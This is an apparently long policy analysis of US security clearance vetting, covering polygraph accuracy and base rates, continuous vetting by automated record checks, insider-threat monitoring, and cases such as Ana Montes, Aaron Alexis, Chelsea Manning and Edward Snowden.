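Doctors face the same arithmetic when they screen for rare diseases, and they usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The polygraph has no such follow-up. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first, it would reduce the 1,598 loyal people who failed to about 256 while still catching six or seven of the ten spies. But repeating the polygraph does not give independent results, because someone who panics at the word "espionage" in one test will probably panic in the next. Bank and travel records are more promising because they don't depend on a person's nerves. The committee thought that combining different kinds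 of evidence should improve detection, but it found no serious research on how well this worked.

The committee therefore advised agencies that continued to use the polygraph to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further. In October 2002, the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) announced the committee's main recommendation, that the government should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees. The Energy Department, whose testing of laboratory staff had led to the study, cut the number of employees subject to testing from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The intelligence agencies kept their polygraph programs.

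### Ana Montes

Ana Montes was already a Cuban agent when the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) hired her as an analyst in September 1985. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) traces her recruitment to Johns Hopkins University, where she had complained to fellow students about American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. One of those students worked for Cuban intelligence and introduced her to one of its officers in New York in December 1984. She immediately agreed to help and secretly travelled to Cuba the following March.

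Montes had held a clearance since 1980, when she worked at the Justice Department. Sources told the FBI that year that she was loyal and "very moral". The DIA did not use polygraphs in hiring when she applied. When an investigator asked about her loyalty in 1986, she said she had criticised American policy but had a constitutional right to do so. In 1991 she admitted having lied on her DIA application about something in her past. A reviewer noted a tendency to "twist the truth", but the agency renewed her access because the lie was six years old.

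By 1994 Montes had also passed a polygraph. The DIA's examinations covered espionage and unauthorised foreign contacts, so the examiner would have asked about exactly what she was doing. She later told investigators that the Cubans had taught her to beat the test by tensing certain muscles. Nobody knows whether this helped. The National Research Council concluded that such countermeasures can work in some laboratory conditions, but if the DIA used a lenient threshold, she might well have passed without them. The agency kept polygraph charts for only 90 days, and the inspector general later recommended that Defense Department agencies keep them for at least 35 years.

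A colleague came closer to catching her in April 1996, when he reported several suspicions, including her part in arranging a meeting between American officials and recent visitors to Cuba the day before Cuban fighters shot down two aircraft belonging to a Florida exile group. A DIA investigator interviewed Montes that November. She had expected routine questions about her clearance, and she relaxed when she realised he was asking about the shootdown. Other witnesses supported her account of the meeting, so the investigator could not substantiate the allegation. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, she passed another reinvestigation a few months later and gained access to more secret programs.

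The lead that exposed her came from outside the vetting system. Jim Popkin's *Code Name Blue Wren* (2023) reports that American intelligence learned from intercepted Cuban communications that an unidentified Cuban agent was working inside the US government. The FBI made little progress until an analyst at the National Security Agency took the clues to the DIA in 2000. The agent had apparently visited the American base at Guantánamo Bay in July 1996 and had some connection with SAFE, a computer system DIA analysts used. The investigator who had interviewed Montes four years earlier searched the DIA's travel records and found her name.

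The clues had raised the base rate in Bayes' rule by narrowing the search from any spy among thousands of DIA employees to one particular spy among the few who had visited Guantánamo in the right month. FBI agents secretly searched her apartment, found traces of messages to her handlers on a laptop, and arrested her on 21 September 2001, after more than 16 years of espionage. One Defense Department counterintelligence official told the inspector general that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

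Montes lacked many of the risk factors that vetting looks for. She spied from conviction, lived modestly and memorised secrets at her desk so guards would never find a document in her bag. Her case alone cannot show how often polygraphs fail. Aldrich Ames, a better-paid spy, also passed tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow. The FBI never tested Robert Hanssen, who was also better paid than Montes.

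### Admissions

Officials who defend the polygraph often point to what people admit during the examination. The National Research Council heard many accounts of examinees admitting serious crimes and security breaches that background checks and ordinary interviews had missed. Investigators later confirmed many of the admissions, and the committee did not doubt the accounts. Learning about a real security breach is useful to an agency whether or not the polygraph charts were accurate.

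An examinee may confess because he believes the machine can expose him, even if it can't. Some people confess before the examiner records a chart. The committee compared the polygraph to older rituals in which a priest or shaman used a special procedure to expose liars. Those rituals also produced confessions. A trained foreign agent who knows the test's limits is much less likely to confess than a nervous clerk.

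Edward Lee Howard's case shows that polygraph admissions can lead to a dismissal without preventing espionage. The CIA hired him in 1981, although he had admitted to past drug use, and prepared him for a posting to Moscow. In polygraph examinations in 1983 he made further admissions about drugs and petty theft, and the CIA dismissed him that May. By then he knew how the agency ran agents in Moscow and who some of them were. Bitter about losing his job, he later sold this information to the KGB. Investigators blamed him for helping to expose Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer and one of the CIA's most valuable sources. The KGB arrested Tolkachev in 1985, and the Soviet authorities executed him in 1986. Information from a KGB defector led the FBI to Howard in the summer of 1985, but that September he escaped surveillance in New Mexico and fled to Moscow.

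The polygraph had revealed real problems in Howard's past, but it could not have detected espionage he hadn't yet committed. Dismissing him kept him from learning more secrets, but it also gave him a grievance, and he still remembered the secrets he had already learned. The CIA could have reduced the risk by testing him before telling him about operations in Moscow, or by changing those operations after it dismissed him.

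The polygraph worked better in the case of Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Russia. He performed badly in routine tests in late 1995, and investigators then found unexplained deposits that followed his foreign trips. FBI agents arrested him in November 1996. The CIA used the test results as a reason to look for better evidence, as the committee would later recommend.

### Deterrence

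The prospect of a test might also discourage people from spying or from applying for sensitive jobs. The National Research Council thought this likely, but found almost no scientific evidence on how large the effect was. The effect is hard to measure because a person who decides not to spy leaves no trace. Deterrence also depends on people believing that the test works, and Montes's handlers had presumably told her otherwise.

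A lenient threshold might preserve much of the deterrent without accusing many loyal people. The Defense Department seemed to take this approach. In one set of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, only 290 people, or about 3 per cent, reacted significantly or provided substantive information. But potential spies would have less to fear if they knew that hardly anyone failed. A test lenient enough to spare most loyal employees will also miss most spies who take it and stay calm.

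Strict testing can also deter loyal people. A good engineer may turn down a job rather than risk an accusation she can't disprove, and those who fail can wait years for their cases to be resolved. A commission on FBI security reported that the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers effectively suspended. The commission said this had "a devastating effect on morale".

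### Accuracy research since 2003

Later studies have not settled the dispute. In 2011 the American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body, pooled studies of the techniques it considered valid. Excluding inconclusive results, it reported accuracy of about 89 per cent for single-issue tests and 85 per cent for tests covering several issues. The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the newer research in 2019, found that its quality had improved little, and saw no reason to change the National Research Council's conclusions.

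Much of the disagreement is about how researchers decide who was really lying. Field studies often rely on confessions, but examiners seek them mainly from people who fail, so a liar who passes usually never enters the data. An innocent person who fails usually has nothing to confess and is also left out. The remaining cases are mostly those in which the test was right, which makes it look more accurate than it is.

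Examiners' own experience can mislead them in the same way. An article published by the Center for Inquiry (2005) cites an examiner who told the Minnesota legislature in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had never been shown to have made a mistake. He may have been sincere, but agencies usually turn to the polygraph when other evidence is weak, so often nothing could have proved him wrong.

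Nelson (2015), in *Scientific Basis for Polygraph Testing*, a review in the profession's own journal, also considers whether polygraph results improve decisions by people who already have other information. This is a fairer standard than perfection, since an investigator with good reason to suspect someone can learn from a test that multiplies the odds by five. But even the association's figures would not much change the outcome of general screening. A test that correctly classified 85 per cent of both spies and loyal employees would still fail about 1,500 loyal people in the committee's imaginary workforce, along with eight or nine spies.

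### Polygraphs and leaks since 2025

Since 2025 the Trump administration has used polygraphs more widely to look for people who talk to the press. The Homeland Security Department began testing employees early that year after leaks about immigration raids. In March the Defense Secretary's chief of staff ordered a leak investigation that would include polygraphs, and the FBI also began testing staff to trace leaks. The *New York Times* reported in July that the FBI had asked some senior employees whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel.

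Officials argue that leaks can endanger agents and ruin operations, and that employees with access to secrets have agreed to protect them. The arithmetic is also more favourable than in a search for spies, at least when a particular document has leaked and few people had seen it. If one of 20 people leaked it, the base rate is 5 per cent. At the strict setting's error rates, the leaker would probably fail the test, along with about three innocent colleagues. Someone who failed would therefore have roughly a one in five chance of being guilty. That could justify checking their phone records but would be poor grounds for dismissing them.

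Testing people at random loses most of this advantage. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on a draft Pentagon plan for random polygraphs covering more than 5,000 military personnel, civilians and contractors. Suppose 50 of 5,000 had leaked something. The strict setting would catch 40 of them and fail about 790 people who had leaked nothing. Broad questions make errors more likely, because an employee who has lawfully complained to Congress or criticised her boss over dinner may react strongly when asked about disloyalty.

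## Continuous vetting by automated record checks

Background investigations and polygraph tests can only cover a person's life up to the day of the check, and for decades agencies waited years before checking again. The rules required a reinvestigation every five years for a Top Secret clearance, every ten for Secret and every 15 for Confidential. In between, agencies relied on people to report their own arrests and debts, and on supervisors and colleagues to report other problems. Someone with a Secret clearance whose problems went unreported could therefore go unexamined for most of a decade. According to the Department of Defense's *Internal Review of the Washington Navy Yard Shooting* (2013), the department received about 45,000 such reports a year, most of them based on clearance holders' own disclosures.

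### What people knew about Aaron Alexis

Aaron Alexis, a computer technician for a Navy contractor, held a Secret clearance and was next due for reinvestigation in 2017. On the morning of 16 September 2013, he used his valid pass to enter Building 197 at the Washington Navy Yard with a sawn-off shotgun in his backpack. He killed 12 people before police shot him dead.

Seattle police arrested Alexis in 2004 for shooting out the tyres of another man's car. He left the arrest off his form when he joined the Navy in 2007. FBI and state records showed the arrest but gave no details, so an investigator had to ask Alexis, who said he had "deflated" the tyres. The investigator never obtained the police report, which mentioned the gun and a "black-out" that Alexis blamed on anger. Seattle's police were among 450 departments that OPM listed as uncooperative, according to the House Oversight Committee's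 *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2014). USIS did the fieldwork a year before the period covered by the Justice Department's complaint against the company.

This was the cheapest kind of clearance investigation. By 2014 it cost $210, against $3,959 for a Top Secret case, and it did not check employment, education, residence or references. Alexis said he had lived in Washington State from 2001 to 2007 and had worked in New York until 2003, but nobody challenged him. Adjudicators had about 20 minutes for each case. The Defense Department's reviewers later spent two hours on his file and found many inconsistencies.

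The Navy cleared Alexis in 2008 on condition that he resolve his debts, but it had no procedure for checking whether he did. Police arrested him twice more during his naval service, once for firing a gun. His superiors also disciplined him, but they recorded neither the arrests nor the discipline in the clearance database, because his regular duties did not involve secrets. A Navy official told the reviewers, "We like to give people the benefit of the doubt."

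The database therefore showed a valid clearance and no problems when The Experts, an information technology company, hired Alexis in September 2012. The company said its own two background checks had found only a traffic violation, the Lincoln Daily News reported.

The last warnings came in August 2013, when Alexis was working in Newport, Rhode Island. He complained to The Experts about voices in his hotel room. Staff thought he meant noisy guests and twice moved him to another hotel. Newport police alerted the Navy, whose security staff decided he was not a threat, apparently without interviewing him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Police warned Navy officials about Aaron Alexis* (2013), when the company asked the police about Alexis, they said they had no information, although an officer had filed a report. The Experts was worried enough to remove his access to classified information,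 but restored it on 9 August. It did not tell the government, because Alexis had committed no crime and nobody had referred him for a psychiatric evaluation.

Before Aaron Alexis carried out the 2013 Washington Navy Yard shooting, Seattle police knew he had shot out a car's tires, the Navy knew about his later arrests, and his employer, The Experts, knew he had reported hearing voices. Department of Defense reviewers thought each incident looked minor by itself, but that together they would have prompted an investigation.

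Official accounts differ on whether sharing the information would have saved lives. The Navy's investigators said that the killings "would have been interrupted" if The Experts had reported its concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Investigation says Navy Yard rampage could have been prevented* (2014). The Defense Department's reviewers were less sure, pointing out that the clearance process was not designed to prevent such violence and that the database was not a way to get help from a psychologist. Their caution seems justified, since a report in early August would have left only about five weeks for somebody to read it, recognise the danger and act.

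### The Army's trial

The Defense Department already had a computer system that could check more than 40 government and commercial databases for problems between reinvestigations. In an Army trial, it checked 3,370 soldiers, civilians and contractors and found unreported problems for 731 of them, more than one in five. The Army reinvestigated 176 people and found serious problems with 99. It revoked the clearances of 55 and suspended the access of the other 44.

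These results showed how much people had failed to report. But the serious problems the reviewers listed were money trouble, domestic abuse, drugs and prostitution, not espionage. The system also ran checks only on demand and could cover no more than 100,000 of the 4.6 million people eligible for access each year. The reviewers recommended extending automated checks to everyone eligible. They also expected people to report more of their own problems once they knew that the checks might reveal them anyway.

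### From enrolment to a decision

Continuous vetting under Trusted Workforce 2.0 puts that recommendation into practice. Suppose Dana Reyes receives her Top Secret clearance in 2026. Her agency enrols her by sending her identifying details to the system that runs the checks. The FBI can also keep her fingerprints in its Rap Back service, which notifies the agency if police later arrest someone with the same prints. The release she signed with her questionnaire covers these later checks.

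The computers then compare her details with new records from several sources. Each has its own blind spots.

| Records | What could produce an alert | What the records would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | An arrest | A crime that police never discover |
| Credit | A debt sent to collectors | A loan from a friend |
| Suspicious financial activity | A bank's report of large cash deposits | Cash that she keeps at home |
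| Foreign travel | A trip that she did not report | Whom she met on the trip |
| Terrorism | A match with a watchlist | A supporter whom no agency suspects |
| Public records | A bankruptcy | A dispute that never reaches court |

Suppose police arrest Dana Reyes for drink-driving in March 2028. The alert may reach her agency within days. An analyst first has to validate it by checking that the record is hers and not that of someone with the same name. The analyst also checks whether the agency already knows about the arrest and whether it is serious enough to matter under the adjudicative guidelines. If she has already reported it, there may be little more to do.

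If questions remain, an investigator can get the police report, contact the security officer at her company and interview her. An adjudicator then applies the same 13 guidelines as before. He might take no action, send her a warning or require treatment for alcohol problems. Her agency can suspend her access while the inquiry continues. If the adjudicator decides to revoke her clearance, she has the same appeal rights as an applicant. Under the old rules, the agency might not have learned of the arrest until 2031 unless she or someone else had reported it.

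Not everything is automatic. Reyes still has to update her questionnaire every five years and report certain foreign trips and contacts herself.

### Enrolment and alerts

The Performance Accountability Council reported in January 2025 that agencies had enrolled all national security personnel in continuous vetting, but the director of DCSA confirmed to GAO that not everyone enrolled was being vetted. GAO also found that the range of records checked varied. Agencies have since been enrolling people who hold public trust jobs that do not involve secrets, and had enrolled about 53,700 of them by March 2025.

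The time saved depends on the old reinvestigation schedule. If an arrest is equally likely at any point in the cycle, it will happen on average five years before the next reinvestigation in a ten-year cycle, and two and a half years before it in a five-year cycle. A prompt alert would save nearly all of that time, but very little if the person would have reported the arrest anyway.

An early alert is useful only if somebody deals with it. The number of alerts that need review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2025, according to Czyz's testimony for GAO. Wider enrolment and additional data may explain some of the increase. The 2025 rate is equivalent to about one alert a year for every ten of the roughly four million people under DCSA's checks.

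Most of these alerts probably concern real debts and arrests, but they are very weak evidence of spying. Even if all 50 hypothetical spies among five million cleared workers produced an alert each year, only about one alert in 8,000 would concern a spy, so an analyst could handle thousands of cases correctly without ever seeing a spy's.

Nearly all the figures on enrolment and alerts come from the agencies that run the program, and the figures may be wrong. GAO checked clearance statistics from 2024 and found that 86 per cent of the statistics on continuous vetting were inaccurate or incomplete, a worse result than for investigations or adjudications. The seven agencies in that check accounted for more than 90 per cent of the cleared population, according to ClearanceJobs.

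### What agencies and contractors think of it

GAO also surveyed users of the system at 45 agencies, which together employ about 80 per cent of federal staff, and all 45 replied. In a separate survey of 626 contractors, 300 completed it, and GAO weighted their answers to represent contractors in general. Both surveys cover conditions in about September 2024.

The agencies mostly liked continuous vetting. At least 31 of them credited automated checks with reducing risk, saving money or some other benefit, and many valued getting information as events happened. Among the 40 that adjudicated alerts, 29 said the reforms had improved their ability to reduce risk, two saw no change and three said it had declined. The rest had no basis to judge.

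The agencies complained mainly about resources and computer systems. Of the 43 that had to adapt their own systems to the reforms, 42 found it challenging. More than half of all the agencies had worked out how many staff they needed but had not secured them. Several complained about having to handle so many alerts and check whether they were accurate. Sixteen made negative comments about enrolment, and none made a positive one.

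Contractors were less impressed. An estimated 22 per cent said the reforms had improved their ability to manage risk when taking on new staff, while 45 per cent saw no change. About 35 per cent had trouble finding out the status of alerts about their own employees. Another third had not yet dealt with any alerts, so about half of those who had dealt with them had trouble.

This last complaint matters because, in the Alexis case, The Experts did not know about his record in the Navy, and the Navy did not know everything the company had seen. Continuous vetting improves the flow of official records to the government, but an employer who hears little about an alert may still misjudge an employee's strange behaviour. The surveys collected only opinions about risk, so they could not show whether agencies were missing fewer spies.

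### The computer system behind it

Continuous vetting still runs on old computer systems, because their replacement is years late. The Defense Department began developing the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) in 2016, after the theft of vetting files from OPM, and expected to finish in 2019. It missed that date and several later ones, and paused the program in early 2024. Officials then decided to modernise the old systems and move their data to the cloud instead of building an entirely new system.

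By the end of fiscal year 2024, the department had spent $2.4 billion, about $1.1 billion on developing NBIS and the rest on maintaining the old systems. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Czyz told Congress in February 2026 that this estimate was reliable. GAO had not been able to say that about the previous estimate.

She had less confidence in the schedule. The department plans to finish development by the end of fiscal year 2027, but the program had not worked out which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late, or calculated its chances of finishing on time. Program officials replied that such methods did not suit their practice of developing software in small steps with frequent revisions. Past delays make that reply harder to accept. The council had put back at least 46 per cent of the milestones related to NBIS since April 2025, and had moved the completion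 of Trusted Workforce 2.0 from 2026 to 2028.

The delays affect security as well as budgets. A third of the agencies in GAO's survey said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting, and alerts have increased while analysts wait for better tools. In its letter to the intelligence director's office, GAO (2026) still listed vetting risks among the matters needing urgent attention. GAO expected to publish two reviews of continuous vetting in autumn 2026, one on the intelligence agencies and one on the whole executive branch.

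### What leaves no record

Even a finished system could find only what someone had recorded, and the most alarming evidence about Alexis came from people who had spoken to him. Continuous vetting would very probably have picked up his later arrests. It might have missed his statement to Newport police that he was hearing voices, because they did not arrest him and a report in a local department's files may never reach a national database.

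Espionage can be harder still to find in these records. If Reyes came to believe that a foreign government was in the right, no database would record the change. She could meet one of its officers on a holiday she had reported, and the travel records would show only the holiday. If she took payment in cash and spent it on meals and clothes, her credit report would look no different. Large purchases are riskier, as Aldrich Ames's unexplained wealth shows, but investigators still have to ask where the money came from. Ana Montes spied out of conviction rather than for money, so she had no unexplained wealth for them to find.

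Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, sold military documents for about $42,000 between June 2022 and his arrest in March 2024. The Defense Department had announced in October 2021 that all its cleared personnel were enrolled in continuous vetting, so he was probably under automated checks the whole time. If so, his case shows that someone can sell secrets for 21 months while enrolled, though a single case cannot show how often the checks fail. Agencies also look for signs of theft on their own networks through user activity monitoring, which records what people do on office computers.

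### Social media and privacy

A person's public posts might reveal some of what official records miss. In 2014 the House Oversight Committee complained that investigators could not use the internet to gather substantive information about applicants, although many private employers did. Early results from an Army trial suggested social media checks could find evidence of drug use, arrests and suicidal thoughts. The Defense Department's reviewers thought an internet search might have found police photographs of Alexis from his 2010 arrest in Texas.

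In May 2016, the Director of National Intelligence issued Security Executive Agent Directive 5, which allowed agencies to collect publicly available social media posts when they investigate people for clearances. Agencies may not demand passwords, ask people to log in to private accounts or befriend them online to get around privacy settings. These limits protect privacy, but they also make it harder to detect misconduct in private conversations. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, shared classified documents in 2022 and 2023 with a private group on the chat service Discord, where investigators limited to public posts could not have seen them.

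Critics of social media checks worry that an analyst may take a joke seriously or attribute a stranger's posts to the person being vetted. Relatives and friends who never applied for a clearance may also appear in the results. Employees may avoid lawful political comment if they fear losing their jobs over it. That fear is easier to understand after the FBI reportedly asked senior staff whether they had criticised its director.

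A broader objection to financial and criminal checks is that the government runs them on people it has no reason to suspect. Reyes may work with secrets for 30 years, and the government will check her debts and travel the whole time. If she falls behind on a loan, she may have to explain a private misfortune to her employer.

The government replies that nobody has to hold a clearance and that applicants consent to the checks. An alert is also only a reason to look further, since an adjudicator must still weigh the whole person. For social media, officials can point to the ban on entering private accounts and to a rule against pursuing information about other people unless it raises a security concern or triggers a duty to report a crime. The consent argument is stronger for a new applicant than for someone in mid-career, who might have to give up her profession to avoid the checks.

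The courts have given the government considerable discretion in vetting. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), contract workers at a space laboratory argued that questions about drug treatment and open-ended questions to their references violated a constitutional right to privacy. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that such a right exists, but unanimously upheld the questions as reasonable. It relied partly on the Privacy Act, which restricts what agencies may disclose.

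That law did not prevent the thefts of data from OPM, which came to light four years after the ruling. In 2024 GAO found that DCSA had used outdated federal guidance to choose the security controls for NBIS and the older systems. GAO made 13 recommendations and reported in May 2025 that DCSA had dealt with all but one.

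## Monitoring people's work and limiting their access

Continuous vetting relies on records that banks, courts and police keep. Inside the workplace, an agency can also monitor what people do with secrets and restrict which secrets each person can reach. American agencies had no common program for this until 2011, when the White House ordered one because a junior Army analyst had copied several classified databases.

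### Manning and Executive Order 13587

In early 2010, Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old working at a base near Baghdad, copied more than 700,000 documents from classified networks. They included military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan and about 250,000 State Department cables. She carried some of them out of a secure office on a disc labelled as a Lady Gaga album and sent them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material.

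Manning was caught after she described what she had done in online chats with Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, who told the authorities. No monitoring system had detected her. Months earlier, a sergeant in her unit had written memos about her distress but had not shown them to the commander. A court martial sentenced her to 35 years in prison in 2013, and President Barack Obama commuted most of the sentence in 2017.

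An analyst in Iraq could read cables from embassies around the world because agencies had opened more of their files to one another after the attacks of September 2001. Investigators had blamed barriers between agencies for missed warnings. The government did not want to rebuild those barriers, so it looked for ways to monitor the people who received shared information. According to the White House, a committee set up after the WikiLeaks disclosures proposed the new arrangements, and Obama signed them into force on 7 October 2011.

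Under the White House's *Executive Order 13587* (2011), every agency that operates or uses classified networks must name a senior official to oversee their security, run a program to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance every year. The order also created the National Insider Threat Task Force, which the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly lead. The task force drafted 26 minimum standards, which President Obama issued in November 2012. They cover contractors as well as government staff and require agencies to train employees to report worrying behaviour by colleagues.

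### What agencies record

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017) lists five things an agency's user activity monitoring software must be able to do. It must record keystrokes, capture the full content of emails and chats, take screenshots, follow a file after someone renames or moves it, and tie each record to a particular person. An ordinary audit log might show that Dana Reyes, the hypothetical engineer, opened a file at 3 pm, while user activity monitoring can also show what she typed into it.

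The standards require monitoring on classified networks, and some agencies extend it to unclassified ones. Employees sign an agreement acknowledging the monitoring, and a banner on the screen reminds them of it.

Agencies collect more than computer records. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) describes a central office, usually called a hub, that combines information from security, counterintelligence, human resources and the computer department. Each may hold something that looks trivial by itself. The guide's list of useful personnel records includes performance reviews, travel vouchers, docked pay, mental health records and equal opportunity complaints. The inclusion of these complaints is troubling, because an employee who complains of discrimination may give the hub a reason to look at her more closely.

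The hub also needs reports from colleagues, because much misconduct doesn't involve a computer network. Researchers at the Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center found that 73 per cent of the insiders they studied took material without using technology. Most often they hid it in a bag or in their clothes, and eleven memorised information, as Ana Montes did.

### From a logged event to an inquiry

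Suppose Reyes copies 600 design files to a new folder at 11 pm on a Sunday. The monitoring software logs each copy under her name. Her agency has set a trigger, a rule that produces an alert when activity meets certain conditions. The rule might specify more than 300 files copied outside working hours, or it might compare her activity with her own past behaviour and that of people in similar jobs.

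An analyst in the hub then checks whether the copying has an ordinary explanation. Personnel records may show that Reyes changed teams on Friday and that her new supervisor needed the files by Monday, in which case the analyst can close the matter. If nothing explains the copying, the hub can open a preliminary inquiry, look at the screen captures and speak to her supervisor. The agency must refer the case to the FBI if it finds signs that classified information may have gone to a foreign power. It can refer less serious problems to its security office, human resources or an employee assistance program.

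False alarms can arise at each stage. A trigger detects unusual behaviour, and most unusual behaviour at work has an innocent cause, such as a deadline or a colleague's illness. Comparing people with their own past behaviour works badly when they have just changed jobs. An automated script running under Reyes's account may be mistaken for Reyes herself. Combining weak signals at the hub can add to the problem, because an analyst who knows about her old debts may suspect theft from a file transfer he would otherwise have ignored. The same methods can also miss a thief whose job involves copying thousands of files.

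Executive Order 13587 forbids agencies from using insider threat programs to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. But software that captures all of an employee's email will also capture any message to an inspector general, and an analyst may have to read the message to find out that it is protected. Some agencies have supervisors or outsiders check what the analysts look at.

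### How accurate anomaly detection is

The base rate limits this kind of monitoring just as it limits the polygraph. In 2000 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson imagined a network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of which belonged to intrusions. A detector that caught all 20 would have to wrongly flag no more than one innocent record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

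Ted Senator and colleagues (2013) ran one of the more realistic tests, in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*. They had records of about 5,500 employees of a company, who produced roughly 5.5 million logged actions a day. A separate team inserted staged misconduct into the data. The best result was an accuracy index of 0.979. The National Research Council gave laboratory polygraphs 0.86 on the same scale. Staged misconduct was 65 times as common in the 50 person-days ranked most suspicious as in a random sample. That would greatly help an analyst, but if only one person-day in 100,000 involved spying and the software did equally well, a flagged person-day would still have only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of involving spying.

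Duc Le, Nur Zincir-Heywood and Malcolm Heywood reported in 2020 that their software caught up to 85 per cent of malicious insiders while wrongly flagging 0.78 per cent of innocent users. At those rates, it would flag eight or nine of the ten spies in the council's hypothetical workforce of 10,000, along with 78 loyal employees, which is far better than the polygraph. Among five million cleared workers with 50 spies, it would flag about 42 spies and 39,000 loyal people. An agency that ran the software daily would also get new false alarms each day.

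These rates came from a Carnegie Mellon University dataset in which software simulates a company's logons, emails and web visits and adds scripted malicious insiders. About one in 20 of the simulated employees was malicious. Synthetic data is popular because researchers know which employees are malicious and don't risk exposing anyone's private information. But the simulated insiders do only what their designers thought of, and real employees probably behave less regularly than simulated ones. Senator's team used real employees but staged the malicious activity, so neither study measured how often software catches a real spy.

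Real cases have a different weakness. *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 insider incidents that Carnegie Mellon researchers have collected since 2001. It includes only cases in which a court convicted the insider or found him liable. Such a collection is useful for learning how known offenders behaved, but it contains no innocent people whom software might wrongly flag and no insiders who were never caught.

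Logs are much more useful once an agency knows what has leaked. In 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, printed a report on Russian hacking and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. After a reporter asked the government about the document, the NSA found that six people had printed it and that only Winner had emailed The Intercept from a work computer. FBI agents arrested her before the article appeared.

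### Edward Snowden's career and clearance

Edward Snowden's case tested nearly every protection described so far. The fullest official account is the *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016) by the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies.

Snowden left high school early, and in 2004 he spent five months in the Army Reserve as a special forces recruit before leaving with a leg injury. In 2005 a University of Maryland language centre sponsored him for a Top Secret clearance so he could work as a security guard. During the investigation, one person advised against giving him access. He passed a polygraph and was soon a contractor maintaining computers for the CIA, which hired him as an employee in August 2006.

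He was a capable technician who did not get on with his managers. Within three months, he had complained to one of the agency's ten most senior executives about the pay and postings of new technicians. At his first overseas post, his supervisor recorded six counselling sessions between October 2007 and April 2008. In 2009, he left for a company that ran computers for the NSA.

The NSA looked him up in a shared clearance database on 31 March 2009 and found nothing against him. The CIA's entry on him appeared later, and the database did not alert the NSA to the change. Officials have since fixed that fault. When his employer tried to move him back to CIA work in 2010, the CIA saw its own entry and refused. He kept his clearance and spent part of the following year in a job that did not require one.

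Snowden's reinvestigation was due at about the same time. USIS, the contractor that the Justice Department later accused of releasing unreviewed cases, completed it in May 2011 and reported nothing derogatory. Government reviewers who examined the file in 2013 called the work incomplete. The investigator had not verified Snowden's CIA employment, spoken to his supervisors there, or checked his account of a past security violation. The only character references were the two people Snowden had listed, his mother and his girlfriend.

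Snowden might have lost his access if someone had telephoned the CIA. The call probably would not have revealed any plan to leak, since the known complaints were about his temper and his respect for the chain of command. He also took two counterintelligence polygraph tests before moving to Hawaii in 2012. The first was inconclusive, and he passed the second.

### How the copying went unnoticed

Snowden worked in Hawaii as a system administrator. Administrators often need access to other people's files, and his job included moving large numbers of documents between servers. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he began mass downloading on 12 July 2012.

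Snowden needed no advanced skills. He used common tools that the NSA had installed for legitimate administrative work, and he searched colleagues' network drives. The committee also reports that he persuaded several co-workers to give him their credentials, though he has denied tricking people into giving him their passwords. One of those co-workers lost his clearance and resigned.

The NSA's software did not flag the volume of Snowden's traffic, because moving files in bulk was normal for someone in his job. He also used a type of workstation that the agency did not fully audit. A fellow administrator noticed how much storage he was using and asked about it. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties, and no one inquired further.

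In March 2013 Edward Snowden moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, and gained access to more documents. His new desk lacked the workstation he needed, so he went back to his old building after hours to copy the documents. In May he told his supervisor that he needed leave for epilepsy treatment and flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen reported him missing on 5 June, the day the first newspaper story about the documents appeared.

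### What the NSA changed

Within weeks Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, announced that administrators would need a second person present for certain work with sensitive data. In August 2013 he said the agency planned to replace about 90 per cent of its administrators with automated systems. Its Secure the Net program also included stronger logon checks and closer monitoring of people with special privileges.

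The NSA had difficulty carrying out the measures it had announced. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2016 that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or with permission to transfer data, and had not fully installed the software for monitoring them. In August of that year, FBI agents searched the home of Harold Martin, another contractor, and found an enormous quantity of classified material that he had been taking for about 20 years, including after Snowden's disclosures.

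### The committee's report and its critics

The House committee published a summary of its findings in September 2016 and a redacted version of the full review that December. The committee's main published critic, Barton Gellman, answered the summary in *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*, published by The Century Foundation. Gellman was one of four journalists to whom Snowden had given documents, and he disclosed this at the start of his reply.

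| Subject | House Intelligence Committee | Gellman |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the Army | Snowden had shin splints and later claimed broken legs | Army papers record stress fractures in both legs |
| High school equivalency | He never obtained it | State records show a diploma dated 2 June 2004 |
| CIA performance review | He "doctored" it | He changed only how it looked on screen, with permission, to demonstrate a security flaw |
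| Documents taken | More than 1.5 million | Officials could count only what he might have downloaded |
| Absence in May 2013 | He lied about medical treatment | True |

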